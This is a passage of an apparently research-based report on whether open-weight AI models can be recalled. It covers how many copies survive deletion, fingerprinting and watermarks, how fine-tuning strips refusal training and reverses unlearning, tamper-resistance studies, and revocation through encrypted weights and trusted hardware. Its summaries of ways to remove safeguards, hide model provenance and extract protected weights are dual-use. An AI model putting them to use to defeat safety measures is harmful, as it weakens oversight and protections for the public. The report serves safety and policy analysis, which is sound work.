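Analysts therefore expect most users to run K3 through a cloud company rather than on their own equipment, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. By contrast, the smallest LLaMA model has under 7 billion weights and takes up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Many home computers can run it, and compression shrinks it further.

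### How many copies have to disappear?

Suppose n people each hold one copy of a model, and each deletes it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every copy is deleted is pⁿ, and the expected number of copies left is n(1 − p).

| Copies | Chance that all vanish if p = 0.99 | Expected survivors | Chance that all vanish if p = 0.999 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
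| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| 40,000 | Practically zero | 400 | Practically zero | 40 |

Even if each of 1,000 copies had a 99% chance of being deleted, which would be an extraordinary success rate for any product recall, at least one copy would almost always remain. The last row assumes one copy for each download of Larch, the hypothetical lock-opening model. Larch would have an even chance of being completely erased only if each holder's chance of keeping the file were below about 1 in 58,000.

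Some holders are more likely to delete their copies than others, and for any given average deletion rate, these differences can only lower the chance that independent holders all delete. If each of 1,000 holders had a 99% chance of deleting, the chance of complete erasure would be 0.004%. If 990 were certain to delete and 10 were certain to refuse, the average would still be 99%, but the chance of complete erasure would be zero. The people who refuse are also more likely than average to want the model for whatever prompted the recall.

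Complete removal is more likely when many copies share a host. Suppose one website holds 900 of the 1,000 copies and has a 99% chance of agreeing to delete them all, while the other 100 copies have separate holders who each have the same chance of agreeing. The chance that every copy is deleted is then 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 36%. The expected number of surviving copies is still ten, as it would be if all 1,000 had separate holders, but a refusal by the website would leave at least 900 in place. When a few large hosts hold most of the copies, their decisions can therefore remove nearly all of them or leave most of them available.

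These sums also treat deletion as a single event, but surviving copies can be copied again. If each surviving copy turns into m copies, counting itself, before the next round of deletions, each round multiplies the expected number of copies by m(1 − p). With p at 0.99, the total shrinks only if m is below 100. A copy on somebody's spare drive might never be shared, which makes m equal to 1. But Alpindale's public upload of WizardLM-2 had 9,808 downloads in a month, and if one in 50 of those were kept as a new copy, m for that upload would be nearly 200. The total could therefore grow even if a monthly round of deletions removed 99% of copies but missed that page.

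Taking down a busy download page removes only one copy, but it also makes new copies appear more slowly. The number of public pages may therefore matter more than the number of private copies.

### Counting and tracing derivatives

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. Hugging Face's monthly download counts are the best public figures, but they leave out BitTorrent, other websites and copies passed between drives. They also include automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly, so the 189,033 monthly downloads on the LLaMA page could come from far fewer people. That count had barely fallen from 193,615 in February 2025, 16 months earlier.

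At that time, Hugging Face also listed 590 adapters, 17 fine-tuned versions and 3 quantized versions of huggyllama's copy. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only alongside the original model, so the adapters would be useless if every copy of LLaMA disappeared. Fine-tuned and quantized versions normally contain the whole model in altered form, so they could still be used if the original disappeared. The list may be incomplete because it depends largely on uploaders naming the model they started from, and someone who has broken a licence has little reason to do that.

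Anyone who wants copies removed has to recognise them first. A host can easily find exact copies by running every file through a hash function, which reduces each file to a short code that is always the same for identical files. Changing even one weight changes the code, so this method misses modified copies.

Provenance tests try to establish whether one model descends from another. If the tester has both sets of weights, the simplest test is to compare them. Training usually starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights, while light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. If an unknown model's weights nearly match Larch's, it almost certainly descends from Larch. An evader can hide the match by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the file without changing the model's answers. A careful tester can often undo the reordering, but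 heavy pruning, merging and long retraining all weaken the resemblance. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, since a student model has its own weights.

A tester who can only use a suspect model over a network needs a different method. Before publishing Larch, its developer could have planted a fingerprint by training the model to give odd replies to secret prompts. Suppose there are ten such prompts, and an unrelated model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right reply to each. That model would give three or more right replies in only about one in eight million tests, so the fingerprint could still identify Larch after fine-tuning had destroyed most of it.

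A missing fingerprint proves much less, because further training may have removed it or the host may be filtering out strange prompts. Once the developer reveals the secret prompts in a dispute, anyone can train a model to stop responding to them, or confuse later tests by training an unrelated model to respond. The developer also has to plant the fingerprint before release, so the method doesn't work for models that are already out.

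Watermarks are patterns in a model's output that identify it as machine-made. They often depend on the code that picks each word, and anyone running the model can replace that code. Tse and colleagues say that users can also fine-tune or edit the weights to remove built-in labels. They judge both watermarks and fingerprints harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models served through an API, and they call the monitoring of open models after release "methodologically underdeveloped".

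Tracing a derivative gives a host a reason to delete the file and a copyright owner evidence for a complaint, but it doesn't remove the derivative. Somebody still has to work out who is responsible, which Casper and colleagues note is difficult when a model has been modified many times in several countries.

### What removal from the main hosts still achieves

Removal makes a model harder to find. NTIA's *AI Model Weights* quotes a comment from GitHub that the "default state is obscurity" even for public posts, and that wide availability depends on platforms where people discover and share them. Removal also makes a model less convenient to download and run. The Hugging Face page for K3 gives short commands that do both. If the page disappeared, those commands would fail for new users, as would any software that fetches K3 from that address.

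After a takedown, people would have to trust a stranger's copy. Using llama-dl meant running an unknown person's script, and one standard way of loading K3 lets code that comes with the model run on the user's machine. An unofficial copy might contain malware or secretly altered weights. Experts who kept the official hashes can check the files against them, but casual users probably won't.

These obstacles mostly stop people with little skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from professional teams that can modify a model and share the result. Deleting a popular derivative could stop many ordinary users from getting it, but the team that made it would still have the files and could upload them again under another name.

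A takedown can also draw attention to a model. OctoAI described a surge of interest after Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, as Reddit users clamoured for a model they assumed was toxic and many people uploaded copies. Microsoft might have done better by deleting it within minutes, before many people had the files, but a company can hardly withdraw a model unnoticed just after announcing it.

Hosts could probably do more than the cases so far suggest. Copies of LLaMA and WizardLM-2 stayed on Hugging Face for years under names anyone could search for. If the largest sites had agreed to block the known files and look for near matches, new copies would have spread more slowly, even if the old ones had stayed on private drives.

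If the big cloud companies stopped offering K3, most of its users would lose access, but companies with enough chips could keep running it, as could any host that refused to cooperate. Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own chips, according to TechNode, so a Chinese host could keep the newer model available without American hardware. A US-led removal campaign would probably cut off many customers of Western cloud companies but leave much of the use in China unaffected.

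## Do safeguards built into the weights survive fine-tuning?

Most safeguards do not survive fine-tuning for long. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain them, so a developer that can't recall a published model also can't count on the copies staying harmless. Researchers have reversed some safeguards with fewer than 100 training examples. Models have held up much better when their developers left dangerous material out of the training data. Even so, the largest attack in a 2025 test of that method took only about 17 hours on two chips.

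### Filters and refusals

A hosted model usually has safeguards both in its weights and in separate filters that check requests and answers, such as the classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned. A developer can publish its filters with an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but users can run the model without them. Honest businesses may keep the filters on, but the developer has to rely on the safeguards in the weights against anyone else.

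The usual safeguard in the weights is refusal training. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast body of text. The developer then trains it further on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or asks people to rate its answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. If the developer of Larch, the hypothetical lock-opening model, did this with questions about locks, Larch would decline to answer them, but its weights would still hold whatever it had learned about locks in pretraining.

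A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), likened the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can remove this wrapper. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it still did as well as before on general tests.

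Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the data is harmless and commonly used. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes might therefore make it refuse less often without meaning to.

### Unlearning, and how the knowledge comes back

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. The developer adjusts a finished model's weights until the model does badly on one subject, such as dangerous virology, while a second training goal protects its other abilities. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

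*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The test used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but the answers are not hazardous in themselves. RMU lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%.

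The researchers then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The attacks raised the average score to 64.9%, reversing about 86% of the drop RMU had caused.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites several studies in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. Nobody could teach a model virology from scratch with so few examples, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

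*Deep Ignorance* provides even clearer evidence. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that diverts a model's internal activity from its usual course when the model processes dangerous text. The method quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't teach the dangerous material to models that had never learned it, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the model and only made it hard to reach.

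Unlearning does have the advantage of leaving most of a model's general knowledge intact. RMU lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a test of general knowledge by only 1.5 percentage points. A developer could reasonably use it to keep casual users from stumbling on dangerous answers, but not rely on it to stop someone willing to retrain the model.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed a method called TAR to build safeguards that would withstand fine-tuning. It starts with a form of unlearning, then trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and checks how well the copy can handle dangerous text. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

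If θ stands for the weights, the developer is looking for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

a · E[D(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

D measures how far the attacked copy is from complete uncertainty about dangerous text, and E averages this over the simulated attacks. R measures the damage to ordinary abilities. The numbers a and b balance the two aims. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to four times b.

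The choice of training objective for the attacked copy mattered a great deal. An earlier approach made the copy's predictions as wrong as possible, but the resulting models disrupted only the first few steps of an attack and then let the attacker recover. Pushing the copy towards complete uncertainty, where it spreads its guesses evenly over the possible next words, eventually blocked the whole simulated attack.

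The table shows the results for the biology version of the experiment.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Dangerous biology, before attack | Dangerous biology, average after attacks | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR did far better than RMU after the attacks, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and computer security. Few companies would want to publish a model with such a large loss. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one.

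TAR did worse in later tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the original attacks with the training examples in a different random order each time. Changing the order alone could defeat both TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. In two of the settings they tried for RepNoise, the most harmful of five runs was about as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. Using different training software or slightly reformatting the test questions could also change the outcome.

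Average results are a poor measure of security, because an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best model. If each run has a 20% chance of success and the runs are independent, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%.

A single lucky run can still mislead researchers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, on a score where lower means less harmful. In the first run of one test, RepNoise looked much better, scoring 15.7 to BECON's 27.5. In two more runs, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6.

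An attacker can also keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys 15 defences and finds two general strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, so that the attacker's model is useless. All 15 assume a limited attacker, for example by simulating only a short attack, but nothing enforces that limit after release.

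Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences on four open-weight models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained the model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers three times. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 8B at the fastest speed, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 points of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

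Some defences did better than that summary suggests. VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model, and some of the other attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. The six defences also didn't include TAR, though two of them train against simulated attacks in a broadly similar way. But a defence that works on one model out of four is hard to rely on, because a developer can't be sure it will work on their model until somebody attacks that model.

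According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers have tried to break such defences, the best have held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use dozens of examples, so the two figures may be closer than they look.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

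O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before pretraining, because a model can't be made to recall something it never learned. Software first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained so few of these terms that they were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, could then judge the rest by their content. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

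The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection. It must have removed a lot of harmless biology. The filtered models did no worse on tests of unrelated abilities, but someone who wants help with vaccine research might notice a difference.

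O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Filtering was also the only one of these defences to survive training on Wikipedia.

This is a strong result compared with the alternatives, but the attack was small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amounted to about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. Seventeen hours on two Nvidia H200 chips would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. An attacker with more money would also need more text on the subject, and finding it could be harder than paying for the chips. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

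Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages.

It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who already has the right scientific paper could read it without a model. But a model might explain the paper to someone who could not follow it. A model trained on the subject may also be better at finding the right paper, as human experts are, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

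O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about the dangerous subjects, hoping to confuse an attacker. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers to multiple-choice questions.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as using insulting language or complying with harmful requests. Computer security is an awkward case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that stopped a model from finding software flaws, the ability at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, would also stop it from helping people fix them.

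A developer also has to decide on its filter before pretraining, because if it finds a gap afterward, it may have to train the model again from the beginning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and tested how dangerous it could then become. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods.

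For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing and to use a web browser better, and gave it extra practice on biology problems. For computer security, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model then at the frontier.

Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser.

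Training on hacking puzzles achieved much less. The altered model did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the altered model still did worse than o3. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed any task without hints. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw came from handling long tasks poorly, such as by managing time badly or giving up on promising ideas.

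According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" level of danger in either field. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish.

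OpenAI was evaluating its own model, gpt-oss, and wanted to release it. But it attacked the model with far more resources than most academic researchers have, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The comparison with rival open-weight models was also somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

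A more serious problem with comparing each open-weight model to those already available is that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can all look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider each model's absolute level of danger.

### Why filtering seemed to fail in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but found little sign that this had reduced the model's knowledge of biology. The company reused an existing filter for material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing,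 the two did about equally well on biology.

This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it. Suppose 200 documents in the training data explain a laboratory technique. If the developer deletes half of them, the model can still learn the technique from the other 100, but it may never learn it from the two that remain after deleting 99%.

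The studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether models knew particular facts, whereas several of OpenAI's tests asked models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. A model that reasons well might find these mistakes using general biology that no filter would remove. O'Brien and colleagues also made a better comparison, between filtered and unfiltered models with the same design and amount of training. Gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differed in many ways besides their biology data, and some of those differences could have hidden a modest effect of filtering.

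Wallace and colleagues found that halving the biology data made little difference, and concluded that an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. They did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as one way an attacker might get further than they did.

### Modular training

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the material and another without it, but pretraining a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from a single training run. The researchers include staff from the software company AE Studio and from Anthropic.

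The GRAM method adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the main network only part of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge then collects in the module. A developer could keep the module for approved users of a hosted service and delete it from the published weights.

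Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, removal held up about as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method. Supporting five combinations of subjects took a fifth of the computing power that five separately filtered models would have needed.

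GRAM removed more of a model's knowledge of a subject than filtering did when the developer had labelled only half of the data by subject. Roland and colleagues found that an ordinary model would need 60% of its training to predict text on the removed subject as well as the GRAM model did, and 85% to match the filtered model. They think that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. Filtering has no similar way to limit what a model learns from a document the filter misses.

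The 60% figure also means that removal is far from complete, although some of what remains is general skill with language. Encouragingly, the gap between restricted and ordinary models grew with model size. But the largest model had only 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues ran the experiment only once at that size. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether anyone could use them for something dangerous.

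Roland and colleagues' attack also used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that a much larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. Nobody yet knows whether GRAM would resist an attack of that size as well as filtering would.

A developer that used GRAM would have to guard the modules it kept back. In the main experiment, each module had about 49 million weights, which at two bytes per weight is a file of roughly 100 megabytes. A thief who published one of these files could restore the missing ability for everyone who had downloaded the rest of the model.

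In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* described applying the same basic technique to models with up to 32 billion weights. The removable parts were added after pretraining. This may help a developer remove bad habits that a model picks up in later training, but it wouldn't remove dangerous knowledge already in the original weights.

### What a tamper test can prove

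A successful attack shows that breaking a safeguard takes no more effort than the testers used, while a failed attack shows that it takes more, but only with the methods, data and tools they tried. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for household safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or more time.

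The result therefore means little unless the testers say what kind of attacker they assumed, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend $1 million or more, about 10,000 times the estimated $100 cost of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Neither budget was wrong, but a safeguard that survives a $100 attack has not been shown to stop a criminal group, let alone a government.

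Most tests of tamper-resistant models try only fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that pruning, quantizing or merging models can also weaken safeguards, and that researchers have not yet properly studied these methods as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

The measurements have weaknesses too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They removed many of the questions that models could answer by such tricks, but neither a perfect score nor a low one on the rest would show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

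Even a good test goes out of date, because better training methods, new scientific papers and cheaper chips can all reduce the effort an attacker needs, while the published weights stay the same.

Only one attacker has to succeed in removing the safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified copy can spread to many users, who then don't need the skill or equipment to remove them. If breaking a safeguard cost $1 million and 10,000 people used the result, that would be $100 per person. OpenAI's test showed what its own researchers could get gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025, but anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again with later tools.

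## Can weights be made to stop working on command?

A developer can make weights stop working on command if it encrypts them before release and lets them run only on hardware that hides them from the machine's owner. Google supplies its Gemini models this way to customers who want to run them on their own premises. The method cannot disable weights that are already public, such as those of Kimi K3, and it fails permanently once somebody extracts a model's unencrypted weights.

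### Encrypted weights and trusted hardware

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can use it without a key, which is a short secret number. Encrypting a model's weights is easy, but the weights normally have to be decrypted before a chip can run the model. If the customer's own software decrypts them, the customer can save the decrypted copy and never need the key again.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format that works on ordinary computers. A key server can check each user's licence before sending the key, so someone who copies the file without a licence can't load it. But a licensed user who controls the computer could probably read the weights out of its memory, so the format makes copying harder without preventing it.

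A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Remote attestation lets a developer check what is running there before sending a key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes MLCapsule, a system published in 2021 that ran a model in a protected area of the user's own device. Large models run mostly on GPUs, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed in GPU memory. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have their own protection.

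### One request and one revocation

Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical lock-opening model, had sold an encrypted copy to an engineering firm instead of publishing its weights. Under the design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the firm would start Larch roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares a disk image with the software that runs them. It also sets a policy on which software, firmware and chips may receive the key.
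2. The firm starts the image on an approved server. The processor loads it into protected memory and computes a hash of what it loaded.
3. The processor and the GPU sign a report of these measurements. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, and no software can read it.
4. A verification service compares the report with the expected values. If they match, a key server sends the key into the protected memory, where the software decrypts Larch.

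An employee then asks Larch a question about a door design. The question travels over the firm's network to the protected machine, where Larch produces an answer and sends it back. The developer sees neither the question nor the answer. If the firm changed the software to save a copy of the weights, the hash would change too, and the key server would withhold the key the next time Larch started.

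Suppose a researcher discovers what Larch can do to locks. The developer sets the key server to refuse all further requests for Larch's key, which NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* calls "emergency disablement of key release". The firm still has the encrypted file but can't start Larch again.

However, a copy that is already running has its key. Das (2026) notes in *Beyond Attestation*, an individual inventor's draft rather than an agreed standard, that attestation systems check a machine when a session begins, not each time sensitive information leaves it. If the check happened only at startup, Larch could keep running until somebody restarted the server, possibly months later.

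### Expiring keys and offline machines

The developer can shorten that delay by making the key expire. The software in the protected area then has to request a renewal at regular intervals, and it wipes the key and stops if none arrives. The firm can't keep Larch running by unplugging the network cable, because that would block the renewals.

Google uses a similar mechanism for a product called Gemini on GDC connected API. The customer buys an approved server, and Google supplies and manages the software. According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, the server must stay in constant contact with Google. If contact is lost for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the protected machines shut down until contact is restored. Google describes this as a security check, but a customer's copy would presumably also stop after about half an hour if Google deliberately stopped responding.

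The length of the interval between checks is a compromise. A 30-minute interval stops a revoked copy quickly, but it also stops an honest customer's copy during a long internet outage. With a 30-day interval, the customer would barely notice most outages, but a revoked copy could run for another month. The protected area also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. *AttestLLM* (2025), a research design for models on personal devices, puts a timer inside the protected area and stops the program if it misses a check. Das warns that an attacker may also restore an old snapshot of a machine to recover permissions the machine has already used up.

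In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale announced an offline version of Gemini for customers who never connect their servers to the internet. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. He also said that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, and that the machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

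These are a seller's claims, and they describe protection against theft more than a way to revoke the model. Google can't send a refusal to a machine with no connection. Unless the software has a built-in expiry date, Google would need the customer to switch the machine off or hand it over. Cirrascale offers fully isolated customers updates by replacing the whole server, so Google could at least withhold new versions from a customer that refused to give up an old one.

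### Keeping part of the model back

A developer can also give customers most of a model and keep an essential part on its own servers. The customer's machine would run its part, send the intermediate results to the developer, and get back what it needs to finish. To revoke the model, the developer would stop responding. The withheld part never reaches the customer, so there is no key to extract.

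This is slow because a language model normally produces one token at a time, and each token needs the missing part. If every exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes at least 50 seconds longer. The intermediate numbers may also reveal something about the customer's question.

The part the developer withholds has to be hard to replace. If a company publishes a base model and protects only an adapter for legal work, revoking the adapter leaves everyone with the base model, and a rival could train another adapter. Once someone rebuilds the missing part, splitting the model no longer prevents full use and has only added the expense of rebuilding.

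### OML and its permission tokens

In *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) proposed OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal"), a way to let anyone download a model while its owner still controls and charges for each use. Some of these researchers work at the Sentient Foundation, whose platform would issue the permissions for use.

A user with a question x first sends the owner a short code computed from it, h(x). The owner combines the code with a secret key k to make a permission token:

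p = σ(h(x), k)

The user then gives the model both x and p. The answer should be close to the original model's if the token is valid, and useless if the token is forged or was made for another question. The owner can revoke the model by issuing no more tokens.

The simplest design would check the token with a line of code that runs before the model. Anyone with the file could delete that line, so Cheng and colleagues look for ways to make the check inseparable from the model.

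| Version | How it works | Effect on unauthorised use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Tangles the check up with the rest of the program | Raises the cost | A skilled team will eventually remove it |
| Trusted hardware | Runs the check and the model in a TEE | Prevents it while the hardware holds | Flaws in the chips |
| Cryptography | Calculates with the weights while they stay encrypted | Prevents it | Far too slow for large models |
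| Fingerprinting (OML 1.0) | Plants secret prompts and replies in each copy | Detects it afterwards | Retraining, or a leak of the prompts |

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider practical today, can't switch a model off. Companies that host the model put down a deposit, which they lose if a secret prompt shows that they ran it without permission. That could deter a business with a reputation and a deposit to lose, but not an anonymous holder who has paid no deposit and runs the model in private.

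Cheng and colleagues also suggest combining the methods. The owner would protect some layers with a TEE or cryptography and obfuscate the rest. An attacker who had removed the obfuscation would still have to pay for many answers and train a substitute for the protected layers, at a cost of

price per query × number of queries + cost of training

If the attack took two million queries at one cent each, they would cost $20,000. Cheng and colleagues argue that the owner can set a minimum cost for even the cleverest attacker. But raising the price raises it for honest users too, and the number of queries an attack needs is hard to know in advance. An attacker who has a closely related public model may need far fewer than one who starts from nothing. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on partly protected models typically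 relied on a known public model.

### "Self-destructing" models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model so that fine-tuning it for a chosen harmful task is no easier than starting with random weights. Despite the name, nobody can send the model a command to shut it off, and it keeps working for everything else. The method resembles the tamper-resistant training that Tamirisa and colleagues later tried on Llama 3.

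The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. Henderson and colleagues wanted the model to identify each person's profession but not to learn to identify their gender. They trained it against simulated attacks, as Tamirisa and colleagues later did, and then let an attacker try 50 combinations of training settings. The protected model learned to identify gender no better than a model with random weights, and it could still identify professions. Simulating attacks of 16 steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

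That is a good result for a very small test. Henderson and colleagues measured only how much the model helped an attacker who had little data. Someone with plenty of data might train even a model with random initial weights to do the task. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance, which Larch's developer did not. Henderson and colleagues say their method makes misuse harder but does not prevent it completely.

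### What one successful extraction does

Withholding a decryption key can't stop a copy of a model once its unencrypted weights have leaked. The thief can run them on ordinary hardware, modify them or publish them without contacting a key server. If a developer places a model on 1,000 customers' servers, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

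While the model runs, its weights are unencrypted inside the protected area, according to Irregular, a security company that studied such systems with Anthropic. A mistake in the software there might therefore be enough to leak them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the company's design does not protect against vulnerable software inside the protected area, physical attacks, or side channels (clues, such as timing, that a chip leaks as it works).

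VentureBeat's article on the offline Gemini server makes the bolder claim that even physical possession of the hardware doesn't give access to the model. The server may have protections that NVIDIA's general design lacks, but NVIDIA's caution seems safer to rely on. A customer attacking a server on its own premises can take as long as it needs, with nobody watching. Cheng and colleagues add that researchers have found a number of flaws in TEEs over the years.

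The worst flaw would expose a chip's signing key. An attacker could then sign a false report that an ordinary computer was protected, and the key server would send that computer the decryption key. The developer could stop trusting the chip after finding out, but it couldn't take back a decryption key it had already sent.

Designs that protect only part of the calculation expose more to an attacker. *Amulet* (2025) describes a system for users' own devices in which the protected area decrypts the weights, disguises them and passes them to a much faster, unprotected GPU. The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* recovered an entire protected model from another design of this general type, because that design reused secrets.

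### If the developer is hacked, bankrupt or coerced

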